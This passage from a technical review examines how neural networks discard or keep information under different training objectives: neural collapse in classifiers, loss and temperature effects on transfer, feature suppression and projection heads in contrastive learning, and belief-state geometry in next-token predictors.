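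Their CIFAR-10 network, which kept only whether the class number was odd or even, is harder to reconcile with the five-label experiment. It may matter that this network had to merge five classes under each label, while the five-label network merged only two. Yang and colleagues also found that the learning rate, weight decay and type of network affected how much structure remained. DenseNet, another image network, kept the original classes apart, but VGG-18 didn't separate them even early in training, and the researchers don't know why it behaves differently.

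They do prove that the structure can arise in a simple case. A network with one hidden layer receives inputs from four well-separated clusters, two for each label. Each hidden unit starts with a random response to each cluster. If a unit starts with a positive response to one cluster and a negative response to another with the same label, it keeps that difference for as much of training as the proof covers. Meanwhile, the units learn the centre of each cluster better than the noise in individual examples. Each cluster's examples therefore form a tight group, with much larger gaps between clusters that share a label.

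### Reading a very small difference

A collapsed representation can still be easy to decode, because decoding accuracy depends on the gap between two groups relative to the scatter within each, not on the distance to other labels.

Suppose the first number in a representation is +1 for the label "cat or ship" and −1 for another label. The second number is slightly positive for cats and slightly negative for ships, with some random scatter. The other label contains two classes that differ in the same way. To separate the two classes within either label, a decoder only has to check the sign of the second number.

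| Average second number | Standard deviation of scatter | Variance within labels ÷ variance between labels | Cats and ships told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | over 99.999% |
| ±0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 84% |
| ±0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0026 | 58% |
| ±0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00000001 | over 99.999% |

All four rows would look like collapse on a graph. The last is by far the most collapsed but is as easy to decode as the first, because the gap and the scatter have shrunk in proportion. NC₁ would be zero in every row, since the labels differ only in the first number.

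Information like this is attenuated, so a little outside noise would hide it, as it did the faint colour in the earlier example.

### Training images and new images

The proof concerns training examples. Hui and colleagues trained several standard networks on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. The variation within classes fell much further for training images than for test images, where it never became negligible.

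They also argue that perfect collapse on new data is practically impossible. Neural collapse is defined for training sets of any size, and if a network trained on ten images sent every new image to the point for its correct class, ten images would be enough to train the best possible classifier.

Other researchers report in AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) that they do see the effect on test data, but at a much slower rate. Part of the disagreement is about how small the variation must become, and under what conditions, to count as collapse. Hui and colleagues keep the size of the training set fixed and ask whether the variation would vanish if training continued forever.

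Collapse on training images and collapse on test images can move in opposite directions. As Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, test images became more tightly grouped and training images less so. They stopped training at the same loss each time, so the training images in the larger sets might have become as tightly grouped as those in the smaller sets with longer training.

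Complete collapse on new images would make a network nearly useless for distinctions finer than its training labels. Suppose a network learns only to separate animals from objects, with five classes in each group, and maps every image to one of two points. A classifier using only those points could identify the correct class out of the ten at most 20% of the time.

Hui and colleagues looked for a milder version of this effect. They trained networks on two broad classes, saved copies at various stages, and retrained each copy to predict the finer classes. Copies that had collapsed more did worse. However, the more collapsed copies had generally been trained for longer, so the experiment doesn't show that collapse was the cause.

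### Shape, texture and colour

Hermann and Lampinen studied features unrelated to the label, rather than the finer versions of the label used in the experiments so far. They generated 100,000 images by combining ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination at different positions and angles. A second dataset showed large letters made of small copies of another letter, with the large letter as the shape and the small one as the texture. They trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one feature, then used linear decoders to look for all the features in the upper layers.

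In an untrained AlexNet, a decoder could already identify colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. In the letter dataset, it identified shape and texture from the same layer with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. Training made the feature needed for the task easier to decode, unless it was already perfectly decodable. It made the other features harder to decode but did not erase them.

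In AlexNet, the unneeded features became harder to decode with each later layer, both in the trained network and in the untrained one. The later layers were also narrow, with only 29 units each in the networks for shape, texture and colour. The fair measure of training's effect is therefore the gap between the trained and untrained versions of the same layer. Even that gap may overstate the loss, because a linear decoder can fail when a feature is still present but has been rearranged.

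Training can also weaken a useful feature. In one set of images, shape and colour always went together, so either alone could predict the label. The networks favoured colour, but when shape and texture went together, they favoured shape. In both cases, the favoured feature had been easier to decode before training. In some layers of AlexNet, the other feature ended up harder to decode than in the untrained network. A likely reason is that the gradient shrinks with the error, so once colour has made the predictions nearly right, training does little to strengthen shape.

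When one feature always predicted the label and a second was only correlated with the label, training generally made the second feature harder to decode, by about as much as an irrelevant feature. The second feature became slightly easier to decode than before training only when it matched the label in 90% of images.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network relies more on an easy feature or on a difficult one that predicts the label more reliably. The inputs were lists of 32 ones and zeros. A weighted sum of the first 16 was enough to extract the easy feature, while the difficult one required a nonlinear combination of the other 16. The difficult feature predicted the label 90% of the time, but the network already relied more on the easy feature when that feature was right 80% of the time.

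When the network wasn't using the difficult feature, even nonlinear decoders had trouble recovering it. But a decoder could still read the individual input bits that the feature depends on with about 80% accuracy. The network had kept much of the information needed to compute the feature but had never computed it. So a failed probe does not always mean that training removed something.

### Where in the network the loss happens

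*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) proposes that sufficiently large networks split into two groups of layers. The early layers, the *extractor*, build representations that already let a linear readout separate the classes. The later layers, the *tunnel*, compress these representations and make them less useful for unfamiliar kinds of data. This split appears early in training and persists.

E and Wojtowytsch's work on shallow networks suggests why compression has to start before the last layer. The final layers of a deep network form a shallow network, which can't map an arbitrary class to a single point. Earlier layers must first arrange the class so that the final layers can do this.

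Hui and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits. The last hidden layer collapsed first and furthest, and the first collapsed least. They describe this result as preliminary, and it isn't clear whether the earlier layers would collapse completely with unlimited training.

The degree of collapse matters when reusing a network. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, trained a 17-layer VGG network on 100 classes of photographs, then tested its layers on other datasets. More collapsed layers tended to be worse at classifying images from new classes (a correlation of −0.60) but better at detecting that an image belonged to none of the training classes (0.77).

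### How the choice of loss changes what remains

All of these networks learned to name classes, but "naming classes" doesn't fix the training objective. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared nine losses and variants on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks with each. To measure how tightly the last layer grouped the classes, they used

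class separation = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall)

with distance measured by the angle between representations. A fully collapsed layer would score 1. They then tested the networks on eight other datasets, either by training only a new linear readout or by retraining the whole network. The table gives five of the nine losses, with the results for identifying models of car.

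| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, new readout only | Cars, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing (targets slightly below full confidence) | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Penalty on large scores | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax (scores depend only on angles, plus a constant) | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
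| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

ImageNet accuracy varies by less than one percentage point, while accuracy on cars with a new readout falls to a quarter of its first-row value. Cars are one of the more extreme cases. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are much broader, accuracy falls only from 92.4% in the first row to 82.2% in the last. Across the nine losses, those that separated the classes more tended to have lower average accuracy with a new readout (rank correlation −0.93).

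Retraining the whole network nearly erased the differences because it substantially changes the later layers, where the losses had different effects. Kornblith and colleagues compared the representations layer by layer and found consistent differences between losses only in the last third of the network, which fits the pattern of collapse by depth. The details that distinguish one car from another were therefore hard to read from the last layer, but the earlier layers were still a good basis for relearning them.

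The ordinary loss also left these networks far from collapse. A class separation of 0.349 means two images of the same class were, on average, 65% as far apart as two images picked from any classes.

A further experiment varied only the *temperature* in one loss, cosine softmax. This loss scores each class by taking the cosine of the angle between a representation and the class's weights, then dividing it by the temperature. If the cosine for the right class is 0.15 higher than for each of the other 999, and we ignore the constants, then at a temperature of 0.01 the right class scores 15 points higher and gets a probability of 99.97%. At 0.08, it scores less than 2 points higher and its probability is below 1%. To lower the loss at the higher temperature, training has to align each image's representation much more closely with its class's weights, so representations of images in the same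 class can differ less.

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, new readout only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% |
| 0.05 | 77.6% | 0.634 | 38.6% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% |

Between 0.05 and 0.08, the network gets no better at its own task but still loses information that would help with another. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of nine losses because so little else changed.

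Tight grouping helps when the new task uses the old classes. When Kornblith and colleagues trained new readouts for the original ImageNet classes on 40,000 images, the networks with higher class separation did better. Those networks also did slightly better on one outside dataset, a set of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are also ImageNet classes.

### Controlling collapse directly

If collapse makes representations less reusable, preventing it should help. Harun and colleagues tried to prevent it in the *encoder*, the main part of the network, and strengthen it in the layers that follow. To keep the encoder's representations spread out, they added a loss term that pushes each one away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. They placed two layers with fixed weights between the encoder and the readout to encourage collapse. They also replaced the encoder's batch normalisation, which rescales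 activations using statistics from the whole batch, with a method that treats each image separately.

They trained three types of network on 100 ImageNet classes, then trained probes on the encoders to name the classes in eight other datasets:

| Network | NC₁, ordinary network | NC₁, encoder with the new method | Error on new classes, ordinary network | Error on new classes, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
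| VGG17 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 49.5% | 41.9% |
| ResNet18 | 1.11 | 1.76 | 49.4% | 47.7% |
| ViT-Tiny (a small image transformer) | 2.47 | 5.77 | 52.7% | 52.6% |

A higher NC₁ means less collapse, so the method worked as intended in all three encoders. But only VGG17 improved much on new classes, and the transformer barely improved even though its NC₁ more than doubled.

Even the improvement in VGG17 depended on the change in normalisation. When Harun and colleagues kept batch normalisation and used the rest of their method, the encoder was still less collapsed than the ordinary network, with an NC₁ of 1.40, but its error on new classes was higher, at 52.0% compared with 49.5%. Reducing collapse therefore doesn't reliably make a representation more useful, even though the two often go together across layers and losses. Spreading images apart helps with a new task only if they spread in directions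 that reflect something the task needs.

The method improved the recognition of unfamiliar images much more. This task uses the collapsed layers near the output. With the threshold set to accept 95% of images from known classes, the ordinary VGG17 also accepted 94.9% of images from unknown classes, and the new method reduced this to 65.1%. The collapsed layers were poor at classifying images from new classes, with an error of 66.4%, compared with 41.9% for the encoder just before them.

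## Self-supervised training that matches two views of an input

A network can learn from unlabelled pictures by matching altered copies of the same picture. Training rewards it for giving copies of one picture similar representations and different pictures different ones, so anything the alterations change becomes irrelevant to the task. In theory, this removes whatever the copies don't share. In practice, networks also lose much of what the copies do share, because a few easy features are enough to match them. But much of the loss happens in a few final layers that engineers remove after training, and the layers they keep contain more information.

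### The matching task

The standard example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. It makes two *views* of each photograph by cropping it at random, changing its colours and blurring it. The network turns every view into a vector z and must pick out a view's partner from all the other views in the batch. The loss for one view is

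L = −ln [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ)/τ) ]

where z⁺ is the partner's vector and the sum runs over all N candidates, including the partner. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. Researchers call this the *InfoNCE* loss, and they call training that contrasts a partner with other candidates *contrastive learning*.

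Suppose there are 1,024 candidates, τ is 0.1, the partner has a similarity of 0.9 and every other candidate has 0.1. The partner gets a probability of 74%, and the loss is 0.30. Raising the partner's similarity to 1 increases its probability to 89% and lowers the loss to 0.12. Lowering all the other similarities to 0 has the same effect.

The loss therefore pulls partners together and pushes different pictures apart. Without the push, the network could give every picture the same vector and match all partners perfectly. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun describe other methods that prevent this without comparing different pictures. One of them, VICReg, penalises any number in the representation that varies too little across the batch, and any two numbers that are correlated.

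### Colour as an irrelevant feature

Random colour changes make colour useless for finding a view's partner, because the partner is no more likely than any other candidate to have the same colour. Suppose a network devotes a fraction a of each vector's squared length to colour, which takes one of two values at random in each view. The rest of the vector describes the object and is the same in both views. Partners then have a similarity of 1 when their colours agree and 1 − 2a when they don't. If a is 0.2, half of all partners have a similarity of only 0.6. Encoding colour makes these partners less similar without helping the network find them, so the best value of a is zero.

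If the alterations leave colour unchanged, the network can use it as a shortcut for matching views. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that a histogram of pixel intensities was enough to tell photographs apart. When they increased the colour changes from one eighth of normal strength to full strength, the accuracy of a linear readout on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of supervised networks from 77.0% to 75.7%. Supervised networks have less to gain because training on labels already leads them to use more than colour.

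von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, measured what several alterations remove. They used computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object under a coloured spotlight, so they knew every property of every picture. After training, they decoded these properties from the network's output of eight numbers. The table gives accuracy for the kind of object and R² for the other properties.

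| Alterations during training | Kind of object | Spotlight position | Object colour | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 42% | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 14% (chance) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour changes | 100% | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the network learned the background colour and practically nothing else. Adding colour changes removed the background colour from what the network learned, and the kind of object became perfectly decodable. So the colour changes made the network ignore colour and also forced it to find something else to match.

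Training on altered pictures doesn't always remove the information one would expect. Cropping moves an object within the picture, but the object's position was still fairly easy to decode after training with small crops and colour changes (R² of 0.69). Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that it can be difficult to design picture alterations that leave only chosen properties intact.

### What the theory guarantees

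von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove when matching recovers exactly what the views share. They assume that a picture x comes from two sets of numbers, *content* c, which is the same in both views, and *style* s, which can change. The encoder g outputs as many numbers as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x̃ is the altered picture. The first term rewards agreement between views. The second uses a version of entropy for continuous numbers, which is highest when the outputs fill their range evenly.

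An encoder can reach the lowest possible loss by computing the content and spreading its values evenly over the output range. Its outputs for the two views then match exactly and have maximum entropy, so every encoder that reaches the lowest loss must meet both conditions. Such an encoder's output can depend only on content, because if it depended on style anywhere, some style changes would make the two outputs differ. It must also preserve all of the content, because a smooth function that gave different contents the same output could not fill the range evenly. The trained encoder's output therefore contains all the content and no information about style beyond what the content reveals.

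This result depends on strong assumptions. The picture must determine all the content and style variables, every style variable must change in some pairs, and the output must have the right number of dimensions. The InfoNCE loss matches this objective only as the number of candidates goes to infinity.

In simulations with five content and five style variables, a decoder recovered content almost perfectly (R² of 0.98 or more). It recovered almost nothing about style when all the variables were independent (R² of 0.07), but much of it when style depended on content (0.80). This is consistent with the theorem, because content then helps predict style, just as shape helped predict colour when most squares were red.

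### When shared information is enough

Whether a representation of the shared part is any use depends on the later task. Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, call the input X, its altered copy S and the information that a later task needs T. They assume that

I(X;T|S) ≤ ε

which means that once we know the altered copy, the original adds at most ε bits about the task. A representation that keeps everything X shares with S then has at least I(X;T) − ε bits about the task.

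Suppose each picture has a shape, a position and a colour, each worth one bit and independent of the others. The copy keeps the shape and position but has a randomly chosen colour. If the later task is to name the shape, ε is zero and the representation contains all the information the task needs. For naming the colour, ε is one bit, so the guarantee no longer ensures that the representation keeps any information about the colour.

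Even in the first case, the representation contains a bit about position that the task doesn't need. Tsai and colleagues prove that any representation that keeps everything the views share must also contain this surplus, I(X;S|T). The training method has no information about the later task, so it can't treat position differently from shape.

Training can identify information that the views don't share. Maximising I(Z;S), the information that the representation Z has about the copy S, rewards keeping shape and position but doesn't penalise keeping colour. Tsai and colleagues therefore add a loss that makes Z predictable from S, which in practice is the squared distance between the representations of the two views. On its own, this loss would give every picture the same vector, so they combine it with a contrastive loss. On photographs paired with captions, the added loss improved later classification,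 but the results depended heavily on its weight. It worked best when it was about a tenth as large as the main loss.

The cosine in InfoNCE already creates some of this pressure. It compares whole vectors, so random colour lowers the similarity between partners, as in the example with a = 0.2. A more flexible comparison could ignore the colour part.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Superfluous Information in Contrastive Representation Learning*, divide the information that a representation z₁ has about its view v₁ in a similar way:

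I(v₁;z₁) = I(v₂;z₁) + I(v₁;z₁|v₂)

Only the first part is also in the other view, v₂. Yu and colleagues use a loss that penalises the second part, and this often improved image classification, object detection and segmentation. Other researchers had argued that removing all unshared information can hurt performance on later tasks. Yu and colleagues accept that some of it may be worth keeping, so they let the user adjust the penalties for each task.

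### Ten bits for 1,024 candidates

The proof about content and style requires an objective that rewards a representation for preserving all the content. But with a limited number of candidates, preserving more content adds little reward once the network can tell the candidates apart. Picking one partner from N equally likely candidates takes log₂(N) bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 candidates.

Imagine a feature that stays the same in both views and has 2^B equally common values, so it carries B bits. A network uses only this feature. It gives the same high score to every candidate with the right value and a negligible score to the rest. If M wrong candidates happen to have the right value, the partner's probability is 1/(1 + M) and the loss is log₂(1 + M) bits. On average, this gives:

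| Bits in the feature | Wrong candidates that match by chance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 10 bits |
| 5 | 32 | 5.0 bits |
| 10 | 1 | 0.83 bits |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.03 bits |

Once the network has learned 10 easy bits, all the other information in the pictures combined can lower the loss by at most 0.83 bits. After 15 easy bits, learning the kind of object can barely lower the loss, so the gradient towards it is weak.

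A larger batch helps very little because doubling the number of candidates adds only one bit to the information the loss can reward. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) confirmed this in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* with an experiment on the part of the loss that pushes pictures apart. They estimate that rewarding 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion examples.

This limit applies to the information that the loss rewards in one batch, but a representation can contain more. When Chen, Luo and Li trained networks on images that each contained eight handwritten digits of equal size, a linear readout could still identify single digits with about 99% accuracy, even though eight digits carry about 27 bits. Presumably the same digit detectors work for all eight, so a network that learns to recognize one digit can also recognize the others.

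### Easy features crowd out hard ones

*Feature suppression* is the failure to learn one useful feature because another is enough for the task. To study it, Chen, Luo and Li placed two handwritten digits on a canvas, kept one at 20 by 20 pixels and varied the size of the other. They trained networks with SimCLR or with labels, then tested linear readouts on the small digit alone:

| Size of the other digit | SimCLR (τ = 0.2) | Supervised | Untrained network |
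|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 98.7% | 99.1% | 16.5% |
| 50 × 50 | 87.5% | 99.2% | 16.6% |
| 60 × 60 | 24.9% | 99.1% | 16.6% |
| 80 × 80 | 20.3% | 99.0% | 16.5% |

SimCLR recognised the large digit with about 99% accuracy throughout. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 raised accuracy on the small digit beside the largest one, but only to 39.9%.

In another experiment, they added channels encoding a random number to each picture and kept them the same in both views. A few random bits made the network's representation of the picture much worse. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make networks ignore the picture completely. Larger batches and other contrastive losses did not prevent this. The random bits did much less harm to a network that learned by reconstructing its input, because it can't reconstruct the picture from the extra channels alone.

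An encoder can reach the lowest possible loss and still suppress a feature, so better training would not necessarily help. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove this for an idealised case with infinitely many candidates and several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the output. An encoder that outputs only the first feature gives partners identical outputs and spreads different pictures evenly, so it reaches the lowest possible loss even though it discards the second feature. An encoder that outputs only the second feature reaches the same loss.

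A network with a lower loss can have a worse representation. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 networks with different settings on pictures that varied in shape, colour and texture, with ten options for each. Networks with lower loss tended to have better linear readouts for colour but worse ones for shape and texture. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet when they varied the temperature and the similarity measure. A linear readout reached 57.0% accuracy on a network that matched views correctly 92.1% of the time, but 64.4% on one that did so 87.8% of the time.

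Robinson and colleagues changed which features the networks learned by making the matching task harder. When they lowered the temperature or used wrong candidates that resembled the partner more closely, readouts for shape and texture improved and those for colour got worse. They explain this trade-off with a second theorem, which states that the best encoder discards any feature that all the candidates share, because it can't help to find the partner.

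One method tries to avoid the trade-off by altering the representations during training. It moves the partner's vector slightly away from the view's own vector and the wrong candidates slightly towards it, which weakens the features the network currently relies on. The network trains on both the altered and the ordinary vectors. Training this way reduced feature suppression and improved results on photographs and medical images.

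Most of these datasets are artificial, as Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge. But the problem may also affect networks such as CLIP, which learns to match photographs with their captions. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) cites a finding that CLIP gives very similar representations to some images with different meanings, and connects this to feature suppression.

### Simplicity bias and class collapse

If the loss allows several solutions, something else about training must determine which one the network learns. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) propose that gradient descent favours simple solutions, such as those with small weights. They analyse a linear network whose inputs combine a class feature (such as "dog" or "cat"), a subclass feature (such as "fluffy" or "not fluffy") and irrelevant features (such as a grassy background).

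When the output has too few dimensions for all the features, many sets of weights reach the lowest loss. The set with the smallest total squared weight keeps the features that vary most across pictures. If the class feature isn't among them, this set discards it, even though other sets with the same loss keep it.

A larger output can therefore help. When Xue and colleagues added a random bit to CIFAR-100 pictures and widened the network in stages, accuracy on the 100 classes rose from 11.7% to 34.1% and then 38.5%. Widening the network also increases its overall capacity, so the larger output may not explain all of the gain. They also prove that no output is large enough if there are very many irrelevant features and the alterations disturb the class but leave those features intact. The remedy in that case is to choose better alterations.

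The same preference can make a network lose differences within a class. *Supervised* contrastive learning treats any two pictures with the same label as partners. Xue and colleagues show that every solution with the lowest loss merges the training examples of each class. Some of these solutions still separate the subclasses of new examples, but the one with the smallest weights doesn't. Merging the training examples is close to neural collapse, and the result helps explain why collapse on training images need not carry over to new ones.

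Xue and colleagues then trained an 18-layer network in this way on the 20 groups of CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on the 100 finer classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell to a low value, while its accuracy on the groups never fell. Kleinman and colleagues had seen a similar rise and fall in an ordinary classifier. The experiment fits the theory, but Xue and colleagues present the link as a conjecture because nobody has proved that gradient descent prefers the smallest weights for this loss.

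### The layers that engineers throw away

In SimCLR, the main network, or *trunk*, produces a representation h, and a small network called the *projection head* turns it into z = g(h). The loss applies to z. After training, engineers discard the head and use h.

They do this because it works much better. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that linear readouts from h were over ten percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than readouts from z. They suspected that the head removes information about the alterations, so they trained small nonlinear decoders to detect which alteration a picture had undergone. For the last three rows of this table, they added the alteration to the usual ones during training.

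| What the decoder had to detect | Chance | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Rotation (four angles) | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| An edge-detecting filter | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

Both layers had 2,048 numbers, so a narrower output can't explain the difference. The decoder often detected rotation from the layer before the head, but barely beat chance from the head's output. The first row is an exception, since the head's output still showed whether a picture was in colour. The loss had pushed against this throughout training, but evidently did not produce complete invariance.

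The trunk can keep information that the head removes because the loss affects the trunk's output, h, only through the head. Any direction in h that the head ignores gets no gradient. The head can therefore remove rotation to lower the loss while the trunk still represents it.

In *Guillotine Regularization* (2022), Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues measured this layer by layer. They added a three-layer head to a 50-layer network and trained it on ImageNet with several methods. For self-supervised methods, linear probes for the ImageNet classes were up to 30 percentage points more accurate on the trunk than at the end of the head. For a network trained with the ImageNet labels, probes were most accurate at the end of the head.

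Changing settings such as the learning rate and temperature also made accuracy at the end of the head vary a lot, while accuracy on the trunk often hardly moved. Accuracy at the layer where the loss is applied is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy at the layer people use.

The best layer to read features from is sometimes before or after the end of the trunk. On satellite photographs and on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, the first layer of SimCLR's head gave the best results. In artificial scenes where Bordes and colleagues controlled the lighting, the colour of the spotlight was easiest to read one block of layers before the end of the trunk, while the object's rotation was easiest to read at the end. In classifiers too, features that the task doesn't need are often easier to read from earlier layers.

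### Supervised and self-supervised networks compared

Bordes and colleagues kept the loss the same and changed only which images were paired. They trained one network with SimCLR's usual pairs and another with pairs of different photographs from the same ImageNet class. With class-based pairs, the gap between trunk and head reversed, and the head became much better for identifying ImageNet classes. A third network, trained on pairs of similar-looking photographs chosen by an earlier self-supervised network, performed between the other two on several tasks.

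They then used a separate network to generate pictures from the representations at each layer. For a photograph of a golden retriever, pictures generated from the last layers of the ordinary SimCLR head no longer showed the right breed. With class-based pairs, every layer preserved the breed. ImageNet has separate classes for dog breeds, so the network trained on class-based pairs needed the breed to do its task, while the ordinary SimCLR network only had to recognise another view of the same photograph.

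Xue and colleagues compared the two kinds of pairs on CIFAR-100 with an added random bit. The supervised version used the dataset's 20 superclasses as labels.

| Training | Accuracy on 20 groups | Accuracy on 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised pairs | 61.1% | 28.1% |
| Self-supervised pairs | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Both losses combined | 63.9% | 35.7% |

Training with supervised pairs preserved more of the information needed to predict the labels, while training with self-supervised pairs preserved more of the detail within each group. Combining the losses did slightly better on both, because each loss rewards the network for keeping information that the other lets it discard.

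Comparisons on real datasets give a less consistent picture. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues trained large networks on ImageNet with SimCLR or with labels, then tested them on 12 other datasets. With only a new linear readout, the results on five of them were:

| Later task | SimCLR | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 76.9% | 75.2% |
| Flowers | 95.0% | 94.2% |
| Breeds of cat and dog | 89.2% | 92.3% |
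| Species of bird | 48.4% | 56.4% |
| Models of car | 60.0% | 68.8% |

ImageNet's labels distinguish many breeds of dog and species of bird, which probably helped the supervised network on two of these tasks. SimCLR did slightly better on flowers, although one might expect training with random colours to hurt it there. The readout used the trunk, which may have retained much of the colour information.

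When the researchers retrained the whole networks, SimCLR did significantly better than the supervised network on five of the 12 datasets and worse on two. But on cars, a network that started from random weights reached 91.3%, compared with 92.1% for SimCLR and 91.4% for the supervised network, so these results are weak evidence of what the first training had preserved.

The choice between supervised and self-supervised training may also matter less than the details of the loss. With a new readout, SimCLR and ordinary supervised training differed by about nine percentage points on cars, while the supervised losses that Kornblith and colleagues compared differed from one another by far more on the same task.

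## Training by predicting the next token or reconstructing the input

A network that reconstructs its input needs all the information in it, while a network that predicts what comes next can treat two inputs as the same if the same continuations can follow both. A trained decoder can recover hardly any of the words in a long text from the last vector of a language model trained only by prediction, but it can recover far more from a network trained for reconstruction. Prediction still preserves some information that doesn't help with the next word, because it may help predict later words. With images, reconstruction uses much of a network's capacity on detail that does little for recognition.

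### Which histories a predictor can merge

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a *belief state* as a summary b of the text so far that predicts the whole future as well as the text itself does:

P(future | b) = P(future | X₁, …, X_t)

This is a sufficient representation in the sense defined earlier, with the whole future as the answer. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes the minimal sufficient representation, in which two histories share a state exactly when they give the same probability distribution over all future tokens.

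*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. The process has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle. An observer who sees only the bits has to infer the current position.

Suppose all three places are equally likely at the start and the first bit is 0. The "0" place always produces a 0 and the random place does so half the time, so the bit is twice as likely to have come from the "0" place as from the random one. The cycle then moves one place, which gives the second row of this table. The other rows follow in the same way.

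| Bits so far | Next place is "0" | Next place is "1" | Next place is random | Chance that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the histories 00, 100 and 0100, the "1" place always comes next, so a predictor can merge them permanently. It can't merge 01 and 10, even though the next bit is a coin toss after both. If that bit is 0, the histories become 010 and 100, and the following bit is certain to be 0 after 010 and 1 after 100.

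Suppose a sequence repeats a three-bit cycle in which two bits are fixed and the third is random. After 999 bits, a network needs to store only its place in the cycle, at most 1.6 bits of information, to predict each next bit as well as possible. If it had to reconstruct the whole sequence, it would also need to store the values of the 333 random bits.

### Information for later tokens

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from processes like this one, then used linear regression to look for the belief states in the activations. In one process, two random bits are followed by a third that is 1 only if they differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the next bit the same probability. The distances between the transformer's representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² of 0.95), but matched differences in next-bit probability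 much less well (R² of 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that did not help predict the next bit.

However, the regression worked only on the activations of all layers together. No single layer contained the full set of belief states, and the last layer represented them poorly. This makes sense because the last layer only has to produce next-token probabilities. In another process, where different belief states always give different next-token probabilities, the last layer represented the belief states well.

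These networks modelled processes with only three to five hidden states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models on 20,000-token prompts generated by 40 artificial processes. Linear regression on the models' activations recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, it recovered them better than regression on the exact next-token probabilities did. The researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, and they didn't establish whether the extra information in the activations affects predictions beyond the next token.

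*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes three ways that training on next-token prediction can produce features that seem useless for predicting the next token. The gradient that forms a feature can come directly from the next prediction at the same position. It can come from later predictions, which read earlier positions through attention. It can also come through shared weights, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at one position tends to appear at others too.

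Rofin and colleagues separated these effects in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, the contents of some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Linear probes read these squares less accurately than those that did affect the legal moves, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for how strongly each source of gradient pushed the network towards its final representation of a square.

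| Source of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| The next prediction | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Later predictions | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Shared weights | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |

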